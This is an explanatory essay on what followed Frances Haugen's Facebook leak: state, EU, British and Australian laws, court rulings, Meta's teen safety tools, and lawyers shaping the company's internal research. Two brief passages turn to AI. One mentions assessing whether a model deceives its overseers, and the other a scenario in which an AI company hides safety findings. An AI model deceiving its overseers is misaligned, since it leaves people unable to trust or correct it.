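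In Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), the group's head, James Steyer, said Zuckerberg agreed to settle because of damaging evidence at the trial and a bill pending in California. Steyer campaigned for such measures, so he has a reason to credit them, but the timing is consistent with his account. Meta had also lost two jury trials and an appeal within five months.

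The case against TikTok suggests that the states would probably have sued Meta eventually even without the leak. Attorneys general announced an investigation of TikTok in March 2022, and more than a dozen of them sued it in October 2024, although no employee had disclosed documents on anything like Haugen's scale. The comparison is only partial, because the TikTok investigation started four months after the one into Instagram and involved many of the same officials, who may have investigated TikTok only because the Facebook Files had persuaded them that the whole industry needed scrutiny.

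## How the disclosure affected laws in California, the European Union, Britain and Australia

California passed the first new statute with a direct link to the leak. Haugen had campaigned for its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 15 September 2022, a year and two days after the Wall Street Journal's first article. The European Union and Britain also enacted large laws on online platforms in the next two years, and Haugen gave evidence to both parliaments. In 2024, without any new leak, Australia set a minimum age of 16 for social media.

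| Law | First published text | Enacted | Time since the first Journal article | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | February 2022 | September 2022 | 1 year | Planned for July 2024, but courts blocked much of it |
| EU's Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | 1 year 1 month | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for the rest |
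| Britain's Online Safety Act | May 2021 | October 2023 | 2 years 1 month | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for children |
| Australia's minimum age law | November 2024 | December 2024 | 3 years 3 months | December 2025 |

A leak can start a law, speed it up or change its wording. The Facebook Files can't have started the European and British acts, because both were drafted before the leak. Its effect on speed is harder to judge, because that requires a guess at how long a law would have taken otherwise. Changes in wording are the easiest to check, by comparing versions from before and after the leak.

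### California's British model

Buffy Wicks, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced the bill in February 2022 with a Republican co-author. It covered any business whose online service children, defined as anyone under 18, were likely to use. The business had to give children highly private settings by default, and either estimate its users' ages or treat them all as children. Before launching a new feature, it had to assess in writing how the feature might harm children.

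The best evidence of the leak's influence is *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022), an analysis the California Senate Judiciary Committee prepared for a hearing that June. It refers to the "startling revelations" that followed Haugen's disclosure and quotes the Journal's Instagram article at length, including the "one in three teen girls" slide and the percentages for suicidal thoughts. California's senators were therefore reading some of the weakest numbers in the disclosure. This probably mattered little to the bill, because the case for private default settings doesn't depend on how many girls feel worse about their bodies.

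According to the same analysis, Wicks modelled the bill on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of rules on children's data. Companies had to follow the code from 2 September 2021, eleven days before the first Journal article. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it and campaigning for it. One of this bill's two sponsors was the 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity. Its founder, Beeban Kidron, is a member of the House of Lords and had secured the amendment that led to the British code. She would probably have tried to get other countries to adopt the code even if Haugen had not copied any documents.

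The leak very likely helped the proposal pass, though it was not the source of it. The analysis also quotes a Journal story of May 2020, based on an internal Facebook presentation, which said that the company's algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisive material. That story drew attention but did not lead to a law like this one. By 2022 the sponsors had a finished text that was already in use in another country, and Haugen had made the subject hard to ignore. In Kingdon's terms, California had the ready proposal that the US Senate lacked when it heard Haugen's testimony.

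The phrase "internal company research" in the final act may also come from the leak. The act counts a service as likely to be used by children if such research finds that they make up a significant part of its audience. The Facebook documents had just shown how much of this research companies do, but the link is a guess.

TechNet, a technology lobby group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it unanimously. The industry had more success challenging the law in court.

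### Why the courts blocked the code

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, sued in December 2022, before the code took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. In September 2023 a federal judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked the whole code with a preliminary injunction, which stops a law from being enforced while the case continues. The case has gone twice to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

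In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the injunction but continued to block the requirement that companies write risk assessments. Companies would have had to state whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, then plan how to reduce that risk. The judges thought this requirement likely compelled companies to speak and made them censor content for the state.

Losing the assessments mattered because they were the part of the code closest to Haugen's disclosure. They had to cover whether algorithms could harm children and whether features such as autoplay and notifications kept them online for longer. The attorney general could have required companies to hand them over within five days, which would have given California a legal way to get the kind of document that Haugen had to photograph. A similar rule for AI developers might fare better in court, since assessing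 whether a model deceives its overseers doesn't require a company to judge which lawful posts are harmful. But developers could still argue that the state was forcing them to speak.

Freeman suspended the whole code again in March 2025, for a new reason. She held that the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" made the law depend on a website's content, so every duty in it had to pass strict scrutiny. California appealed again, and the Ninth Circuit reversed most of her order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided on 12 March.

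The judges lifted the block on the code as a whole and on the age-estimation rule, mainly for a procedural reason. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a provision entirely instead of exempting one company from it. The Supreme Court had said in 2024 that a challenger must first set out the full range of what the law covers. NetChoice had not done so, and the judges remarked that it had been in enough of these cases to know better.

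They kept the block on five restrictions as too vague. Four covered the use of children's data and one covered "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. One of the data restrictions banned any use of a child's data that a company had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. A company can't easily tell what that covers when the children may be seven or seventeen.

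Both sides claimed to have won. NetChoice counts five of the six substantive provisions it challenged as still blocked. In Johnson (2026), *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, a lawyer who filed a brief for Common Sense Media supporting the code says the court has largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to invalidate it. Both claims are accurate, because the court left much of the code standing but blocked many of the rules that would have cost companies the most. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to hold off enforcement the last time the case went back to Freeman and might do so again. The state does not appear to have brought any case under the code.

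### The replacement law

In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 2246, also by Wicks, which repeals California's 2022 code and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Online service, product, or feature* (2026), the aim was to re-enact the parts that the courts had left alone and narrow the rest. The new law drops the risk assessments and doubles the maximum penalties, to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

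The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 2246* (2026) reproduces, also requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent several kinds of harm to children, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". The version before that committee in June had no such requirement. The new duty of care is much like the one in KOSA, which Congress has debated since 2022. The "reasonable child" gives companies a more definite standard than well-being did. Under another clause, the duty does not require a business to remove third-party content or rank posts in any particular way. The clause should make the duty harder to attack as a restriction on speech, but it will also make the duty harder to enforce against a recommendation algorithm.

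A second law signed the same day goes further. From January 2027, it bars platforms from giving users under 16 a feed that recommends posts based on their activity, or videos that play automatically, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*, which expects court challenges to many of these provisions. Penalties reach $50,000 per child for a knowing violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Covered Platform Age Restrictions and Establishes e-Safety Advisory Commission*. The first of these new rules will start more than five years after the leak. On the scale of government responses, California reached the fourth step, a new statute, in one year and is still trying to get it upheld.

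### What changed in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. The European Commission proposed it on 15 December 2020, nine months before the Facebook Files. The proposal required platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, pay for independent audits and open data to approved researchers. It therefore already included the outside oversight and access to Facebook's data that Haugen later requested from the US Senate.

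Haugen spoke to the European Parliament's internal market committee on 8 November 2021, while its members were still negotiating their position on the Digital Services Act. The national governments agreed their position on 25 November, the committee voted on 14 December, and the full Parliament voted on 20 January 2022. The institutions settled the final text on 23 April 2022. Several passages relevant to her evidence changed between the proposal and the final act.

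| Subject | Commission's proposal, December 2020 | Final act, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Where risks come from | How the service functions and how people use it | Also its design, including its algorithms |
| Harm to minors and to health | Effects on children's rights, and harm from deliberate manipulation of the service | Any foreseeable harm to minors, public health or a person's physical and mental well-being |
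| When a platform must assess risks | Once a year | Once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| Who can apply for internal data | Researchers at academic institutions | Researchers at non-profit research organisations more broadly |
| Public data | No separate right | A right of access for a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit bodies |
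| Trade secrets | Platforms may object to a request on this ground | Platforms may still object |

The second row matters most because it concerns harm to teenagers' mental health from an app working as intended, which is the kind of harm the Instagram research described. This would have been hard to cover under the proposal, except as an infringement of children's rights, but the final act covers it directly. Parliament's version of January 2022 even mentioned behavioural addiction.

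Members of the committee had tabled some 2,000 amendments by the summer of 2021, before anyone outside the Journal had seen Haugen's documents, so negotiators already had many of the ideas to choose from. Her evidence may have helped some of those ideas survive, and AIWI says that her disclosures "fed into" the act, but no more precise claim is safe.

Haugen's requests had mixed results. She warned the committee against exempting news publishers from moderation, because propagandists would pose as publishers. Parliament rejected the exemption, which disinformation researchers had also lobbied against. She also worried that companies would use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold data, and the final Digital Services Act still lets them raise that objection.

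There is better evidence on whether the leak sped up the Digital Services Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the proposal, met Haugen that November and called for a deal in the first half of 2022. But France already wanted one during its six-month presidency of the EU's Council, which began in January, and negotiators reached agreement the day before the second round of the French presidential election. The Commission had proposed a companion law, the Digital Markets Act, on the same day in December 2020. That law concerns competition, which Haugen's documents contained little about, and the institutions agreed it on 24 March 2022, a month before the Digital Services Act. Even if the leak sped up the negotiations on the Digital Services Act, they took longer than those on a similar law that had no such leak.

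### The Commission's cases against Meta

The act gave the Commission new powers over large platforms, but the Commission has used them slowly. It opened two sets of proceedings against Meta in April and May 2024 and has issued preliminary findings of breach on five subjects. These findings are formal accusations that Meta can answer, and the Commission has not yet fined the company under the act.

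The finding closest to the Facebook Files came in July 2026, when the Commission concluded that Meta had not properly assessed how the design of Instagram and Facebook affects users' physical and mental well-being, especially that of minors. Point.md's *CE* reports that investigators found Meta had ignored data on how long teenagers spend on the apps at night. They also found that users could easily dismiss its screen-time limits, including those switched on by default for teenagers. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. Digitec's *EU Commission sees addiction risk with Instagram and Facebook* notes that the Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February.

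This case relies on the wording on design and mental well-being that changed during the negotiations. If Haugen's evidence helped keep that wording in, it may be her most useful contribution to European law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is about as much as Meta has guaranteed to the 47 American states that jointly settled with it in August.

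Researchers' access to data has moved more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That month researchers gained a way to apply for data that platforms do not publish, including the results of tests of new features, similar to Project Daisy, Facebook's experiment with hiding likes. The Commission does not appear to have announced a final decision on Meta's treatment of researchers. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly for obstructing researchers.

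On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises on a different charge legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The company has four months to carry them out. Users will be able to report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. They will also be able to give reasons and attach evidence when they appeal against the removal of a post. These improvements came five years and three weeks after Haugen spoke to the committee, and they have little to do with what she disclosed.

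Three days later, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. Another case, on children under 13, reached the preliminary stage in April.

Under older European law, Ireland's data protection regulator had already fined Instagram €405 million in September 2022 over its handling of teenagers' data, including settings that could expose their phone numbers and email addresses. The regulator opened that investigation in 2020, so the leak did not prompt it.

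### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government published its draft Online Safety Bill on 12 May 2021, four months before the Facebook Files and two years after a policy paper set out the idea. The draft already required platforms to assess risks to children, including those from their algorithms, and put Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, in charge. A joint committee of both houses of Parliament was examining the draft when the leak became public, and Haugen appeared before it on 25 October. No other legislature heard her at a better moment, because the committee's job was to propose changes to the draft.

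The British parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill reported on 14 December 2021, drawing on evidence from Frances Haugen, who leaked the files, and many other witnesses. It wanted the law to focus on how platforms are designed instead of on individual posts. It recommended making a senior manager at each large company personally liable for repeated and systemic safety failures, and giving independent researchers access to platforms' data.

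The government accepted some of this. The final act says that services must be safe by design and must protect children better than adults. Haugen had also criticised the draft for leaving out paid advertising, and the government added a duty on fraudulent advertisements before introducing the bill in March 2022. But consumer campaigners and financial regulators had been asking for that duty for months, and they are a more likely cause. The government strengthened the rule on managers only in January 2023, when Conservative backbenchers threatened to rebel.

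Parliament told Ofcom only to write a report on researchers' access. A separate act in 2025 let ministers create a right of access by regulation. Britain therefore did less than the EU about companies that keep their research from outsiders.

Evidence about the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who killed herself in 2017, may have influenced British politicians more than the leak did. Her father became one of Britain's best-known campaigners for online safety. At the inquest in September 2022, the coroner heard that she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. He concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Like the jury in the Los Angeles case, he could examine one girl's own records, which the leaked surveys did not contain.

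Britain's Online Safety Bill did not move faster after Haugen's testimony. Two prime ministers resigned in 2022, and ministers argued over a section on content that is legal but harmful to adults, which they dropped that November after free-speech objections. The bill became law on 26 October 2023. Its child-safety duties began on 25 July 2025, three years and ten months after the first Journal article. They require platforms to keep children away from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies that break them can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

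AIWI lists the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act among the laws that Haugen's evidence influenced. Her evidence did influence the committee's report, but most of what the report shares with the final Online Safety Act was already in the draft bill or had other strong advocates.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's government introduced its minimum age bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it by 29 November. A Senate committee held one day of hearings and gave the public about a day to comment, receiving about 15,000 comments. The law requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

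Australian politicians took up a higher age limit for social media without any new disclosure from an insider. News Corp, which owns many of the country's newspapers, started a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids" in May 2024, and a radio presenter's campaign, 36 Months, asked for the limit to rise from 13 to 16. Bereaved parents spoke in support of both campaigns. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began work on a state law after his wife read Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. The opposition promised a national age limit in June, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did the same in September. An election was due by the following May, and in a November poll about three-quarters of Australians supported the age limit.

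The leak had some indirect influence, because Haidt uses Facebook's internal research in his case against social media. But most of the material that persuaded Australian politicians was public, and much of it was parents' accounts of what had happened to their children. A parliamentary committee that had studied social media for months reported in the same week the bill was introduced, and it did not recommend an age limit.

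Australia's campaign had run for six months and both main parties had already committed themselves, so Parliament needed little persuading and passed the bill in eight days. The bill was short because it left the hard questions for later. The government gave platforms a year to prepare, and Parliament left the online safety regulator to advise on what "reasonable steps" meant. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only a narrower freedom of political communication that courts infer from its constitution.

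Australia's age limit of 16 took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January the government said that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though that figure doesn't measure how many teenagers opened new ones. Other countries have been debating similar limits. California's new ban on addictive feeds uses the same age, and the law creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission, with a name similar to that of Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

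## What Meta changed in its products and in its internal research

Facebook made one concession before Congress's first hearing on the leak. On 27 September 2021, two weeks after the Journal's first article, it paused work on Instagram Kids, a version of the app for children aged 10 to 12. Adam Mosseri announced the pause but still defended the idea. The company had carried on after attorneys general asked it in May to drop the project, so the leak very probably caused the pause. Facebook does not appear to have resumed the project.

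Over the next four years, Meta added many protections for teenagers to its existing apps. Several of its researchers said that during the same period the company made it harder for staff to find out whether its products did harm.

### Protections for teenagers

| Date | Change | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 2021 | Adults lose the ability to start private chats with teenagers they aren't connected to, and new accounts for under-16s in the US become private by default | Before the leak |
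| 27 September 2021 | Pause of Instagram Kids | Three days before Facebook's head of safety testified to the Senate |
| 7 December 2021 | "Take a Break" reminders, which teenagers could switch on | The day before Mosseri testified |
| March 2022 | First supervision tools for parents on Instagram | A month after senators introduced KOSA |
| 2023 | Prompts to take time away, and daily limits that teenagers can set | State attorneys general were investigating |
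| 17 September 2024 | Teen Accounts | The day before a House committee approved its version of KOSA |
| 2025 | Teen Accounts on Facebook and Messenger, and content settings inspired by film ratings | Private lawsuits were heading for trial |

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), published shortly before the first trials, lists most of these changes as proof that the company has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade. The 2021 entries support part of that claim, because Meta announced the limits on adults' messages and the default private accounts before Haugen's documents became public.

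Three of the announcements came between one and three days before a hearing or a committee vote. Meta can't have built Teen Accounts in a few days, so the vote didn't cause the work, but it may well have influenced the launch date. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025), by a researcher who worked at Meta for more than six years, describes the same pattern. In January 2024, the company announced a scheme to share Instagram data with outside researchers two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate. Congress passed no law on the subject, but its hearings probably affected when Meta made its announcements.

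The early tools had an obvious weakness because teenagers had to choose to use them. According to *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, Meta's internal projections had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking breaks. The take-up reported at the Oakland trial was similarly low, at 1.8%. Meta therefore had good reason to expect that "Take a Break" would do almost nothing.

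Teen Accounts are better designed because they apply by default. Instagram gives a private account to anyone it believes is under 18, limits who can message them, filters sensitive content and mutes notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and a parent can set a daily limit as low as 15 minutes. Meta claims, without giving figures, that teenagers placed in these accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight.

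Sattizahn says Meta lacks reliable data on ages, so any measure triggered by age is weak evidence of care. Meta's comparison with film ratings also needed correcting. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which rates American films, the company added a note that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram.

Under the multistate settlement of August 2026, Meta must replace some of these optional limits with compulsory ones.

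### Tests of the safety tools

The most detailed outside test is Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), which a group of campaigners and academics published in September 2025. Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director who later testified for the states, ran the first round in March 2025 with test accounts set up as teenagers'. In June and July, Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the results, according to Fairplay.

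Instagram listed 53 safety tools for teenagers, and the testers tried 47 of them by sending messages and comments between their own accounts. According to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, they left out two tools because testing them would have required uploading harmful material, and another four because they judged that those had more to do with privacy or choosing content than with safety.

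A review of 47 of Meta's tools found that 30 (64%) no longer existed, did not work or were very easy to get around. Eight (17%) worked as Meta described, and the other nine fell in between.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the report "highly subjective". That criticism has some merit, because testers have to judge what counts as "very easy". Béjar is a prominent critic of Meta, and Fairplay and the two parents' organisations behind the report all campaign for stricter laws, including KOSA. The headline percentage also weights every tool equally, although a default that stops strangers from messaging a child matters far more than an optional reminder. A discontinued tool counts as a failure even if Meta replaced it with something better.

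But Meta's objection doesn't explain how 30 tools could fail. The academics' check makes simple errors less likely, and Meta could repeat the tests in a few days and respond tool by tool. The test results and Meta's claims can both be true. Teen Accounts might reduce unwanted contact on average even if a determined adult can still get round most of the tools. Test accounts can show that a barrier fails, but not how often real teenagers run into the failure.

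A later study suggests that the problem isn't confined to Instagram. According to the Social Science Research Council, researchers tested 86 advertised child-safety features on four platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, to see whether each worked as described and a child could realistically use it. They found 51 (59%) broken, buried in settings or missing. Meta's tools don't seem to have been much better or worse than its competitors'.

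Meta's own research also gives a reason to doubt the tools for parents. In 2023 it began the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends survey, or Project MYST, with the University of Chicago, meant to follow 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. A psychiatrist who described the study to jurors in New Mexico put the number at about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico's case against parent company of Facebook, Instagram enters third week*.

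In early results, 37% of the teenagers reported unintended or habitual use of Instagram, and 28% reported difficulty controlling their use. Neither was associated with how closely their parents supervised them. Supervision could still help, since parents may supervise more closely when a child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit. Meta did not publish the result, though parents deciding whether to rely on its supervision tools would have wanted to see it.

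### Closed groups and lawyers' edits

In October 2021, about a week after Haugen testified, the company told staff that it would make some discussion groups on platform safety and elections private, citing leaks. The change made another disclosure on her scale harder, but it also kept engineers from coming across other teams' findings about the harm a feature was doing.

Some researchers had a further reason to be careful, because Facebook had publicly disparaged the research shown in the leaked slides. In messages that emerged in the litigation, a researcher who co-wrote it asked the company to admit what critics were really objecting to and to "stop throwing your researchers under the bus".

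On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality (VR), where users wearing headsets meet in simulated rooms. Savage said that Meta had not allowed her to study how many children were harmed there. She and Sattizahn were among six current and former employees who had given Congress thousands of pages of documents. Senator Marsha Blackburn was still citing their testimony in May 2026 as an argument for her bill (Lennett, 2026, *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*).

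Sattizahn's later written answers to senators contain the most specific account of what changed. He wrote that when Meta considered a subject sensitive, lawyers reviewed the research at every stage, from the design of a study to the list of people allowed to read the results. They refused some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and they told researchers how to analyse data and word reports. He said lawyers reviewed and edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosure.

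In one case, he found that VR experiences caused emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women. A company lawyer told him to remove all questions about emotion or psychological well-being from his surveys. When he objected, she agreed that the instruction was ridiculous but said they had to follow it.

Meta disputes much of this. It denies that lawyers edit results and says it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Sattizahn answers that the six whistleblowers did many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain about. His objection is reasonable, because the number of studies doesn't show which questions Meta allowed researchers to study.

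The two sides also disagree about an interview in which researchers learned of sexual harm to a child under 13. Sattizahn says that Meta erased the data because keeping it was too risky. A spokeswoman defended the deletion without denying it, saying that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from under-13s without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replies that the team never interviewed the child, collected nothing that identified the child, and had the mother's consent. Whether the law required the deletion depends on details of the interview that outsiders can't check.

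### The crime-fraud ruling

Sattizahn is one witness with a grievance, so it matters that a court has read some of the lawyers' advice. The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in October 2023. The documents Meta handed over included four sets of messages, dated from November 2022 to July 2023, in which its researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had said. When the District pointed them out, Meta took them back and claimed attorney-client privilege.

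Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court, so that clients can be frank and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. The crime-fraud exception removes this protection when a client uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. In the District of Columbia, it also covers other serious misconduct that undermines the court process. The side that wants the documents needs to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that this happened.

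On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that four documents were not privileged, in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those passages. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth a presentation to executives about harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block," "button up," "limit" and "update" their work while Meta was already facing lawsuits on the same subject.

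In October 2021 Meta's head of global affairs denied in an interview that the company commissioned research and then hid bad results. The District also argued that Meta could not say this in public and then hide evidence to the contrary. Williams rejected that argument, holding that a general public statement does not waive the privilege.

The judge stressed that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed any misconduct. Meta told Bloomberg Law that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025).

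In January 2026 two California judges read the same four documents and upheld the attorney-client privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal ruling, by a magistrate judge in the same litigation that the states later settled. The magistrate agreed with Williams that the privilege doesn't protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, but he found that none had been destroyed. Researchers had discussed changes to the MYST proposal but did not make them. They had changed a slide deck on lawyers' advice, but the earlier versions survived, and he ordered Meta to produce the ones it had not yet handed over. He warned that his reasoning would fail if those versions turned out not to exist.

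In May the judge rejected a similar request from state attorneys general about a slide deck and again ordered Meta to hand over the original, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Williams's ruling still stands in Washington. The District's highest court refused to overturn it in July, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal doesn't mean the court fully agreed with the ruling, because Meta had used an emergency procedure that succeeds only when the record "clearly and indisputably" rules out the lower court's conclusion.

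The judges disagreed about whether the advice amounted to hiding evidence, but much less about whether lawyers had a say in the content of research on teenagers. The federal magistrate accepted that the lawyers had discussed redesigning a study and had suggested edits to slides. The Los Angeles judge held that a company may take confidential legal advice on the direction of its future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as it doesn't destroy or conceal evidence. The law on destroying evidence can protect written findings, but it doesn't cover questions that a lawyer removed before a survey began.

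### Project Mercury

Facebook had stopped an important study before Haugen left. In late 2019 its researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to test how the company's apps affect people. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with a group that kept using the apps. With Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, they would collect surveys, the apps' own records and data on smartphone use. The outcomes included well-being, political polarisation, news reading and everyday social contact.

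Like Project Daisy, which tested hiding likes, this experiment had a comparison group, unlike the leaked surveys. The staff thought its design was much better than those of the published studies.

Public knowledge of the result comes from internal documents that school districts suing Meta quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment (2025)*. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Facebook then halted the project. Insurance Journal, among other outlets, reported the filing that November in *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

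Facebook's internal explanation was that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. Publicly, Meta has said that the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon. These may be the same objection. People who give up Facebook know that they have, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. This is a real problem for any such experiment, because there is no placebo for leaving Facebook.

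The concern that bad press had influenced the results is a weaker reason for abandoning the study. Researchers could have relied on the phone data and usage records they already planned to collect, or checked whether people who had seen less bad press about Facebook reported smaller improvements. Some people inside the company also doubted that the press explained the results. Nick Clegg, the senior executive who in 2021 denied that the company buried research, asked whether the media could really account for the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

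The pilot shouldn't carry too much weight, though, because it lasted only a week, it concerned Facebook and not Instagram, and the districts' lawyers do not describe it as a study of teenagers. They accuse the company of lying to the Senate in December 2020, when it answered "No" when asked whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls went with more signs of depression. Project Mercury would not have answered that question, so the accusation is stronger than this evidence allows. But the company's answer was misleading because it left senators with the impression that the company had nothing relevant.

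A year before Haugen's disclosure, one employee warned that if the results were bad and Meta kept them quiet, a leak would make the company look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad".

### Why a company might study less

Zuckerberg warned employees in a note on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, that if people attack companies for studying their effects on the world, companies will conclude that it is safer not to study them.

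The reasoning is easy to set out. Suppose that a study is worth an amount *b* to the company after its costs, that there is a probability *q* of a bad finding, that a bad finding has a probability *p* of reaching the public or a court, and that it would then cost the company *L*. A company that cares only about money will run the study if

*b* > *q* × *p* × *L*

Suppose a study is worth $1 million to a company and has an even chance of a bad result that would cost $100 million if it came out. If a bad result has a 1% chance of coming out, the expected loss is $500,000 and the company runs the study. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million and it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but a leak like Haugen's raises a company's estimate of *p*, the chance of disclosure, and the lawsuits that follow raise both *p* and *L*, the loss from disclosure.

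Instead of cancelling the study, a company can lower *p* by letting fewer people see the results or by routing the work through lawyers. It can lower *L* by softening the language, and *q* by not asking questions likely to have bad answers. Facebook's closed discussion groups, the lawyers' edits and the deleted survey questions on emotion fit these three descriptions. All of them make it harder for the people building the product to learn that something is wrong. Sattizahn wrote that colleagues often lacked the explicit evidence they needed to argue for safety features.

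Legal risks also limit how far a company will go in avoiding research. A jury may punish a company that deliberately avoided finding out about harm, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks. Meta did not stop its research. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, 81% of whom thought social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse. In 2023 it surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries about how much control they felt over their use. The districts' lawyers say Meta never disclosed the results of the 2023 survey or of MYST.

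Laws that require companies to assess risk don't automatically bring their internal research to light. KGI compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok filed in Europe with documents from American lawsuits. Internal studies suggest that each company had classified millions of American minors as showing "problematic use" or something similar, but the European filings largely lacked this kind of data.

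The same incentive would apply to an AI company. In AI 2027, the whole chain of events depends on the safety team writing a frank memo. Lawyers who had studied Facebook's experience might have told the team to report its suspicions in a meeting instead.

### Whether Haugen was the cause

The most direct evidence that the leak changed Meta's research is the testimony of Sattizahn, who worked there before and after it. He wrote that the disclosure triggered a systematic locking down of research. Meta also closed discussion groups a week after the Senate hearing, which is even clearer evidence because the company itself gave leaks as the reason. Staff still had leaks in mind in 2023, when one researcher preferred not to give MYST a catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

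Other evidence suggests that Facebook was already stopping or withholding research before the Journal published its articles. It halted Project Mercury in 2020, and in August 2021, a month before the first article, it refused to give two senators its research on teenagers. Sattizahn himself says that the six whistleblowers' documents show a pattern lasting nearly a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Haugen started it.

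This kind of advice is also common among lawyers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defends it as routine in its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the Washington case and cites a lawyers' guide to avoiding "the internal document from hell". This suggests that Meta's lawyers would have reviewed sensitive research eventually, even without a whistleblower.

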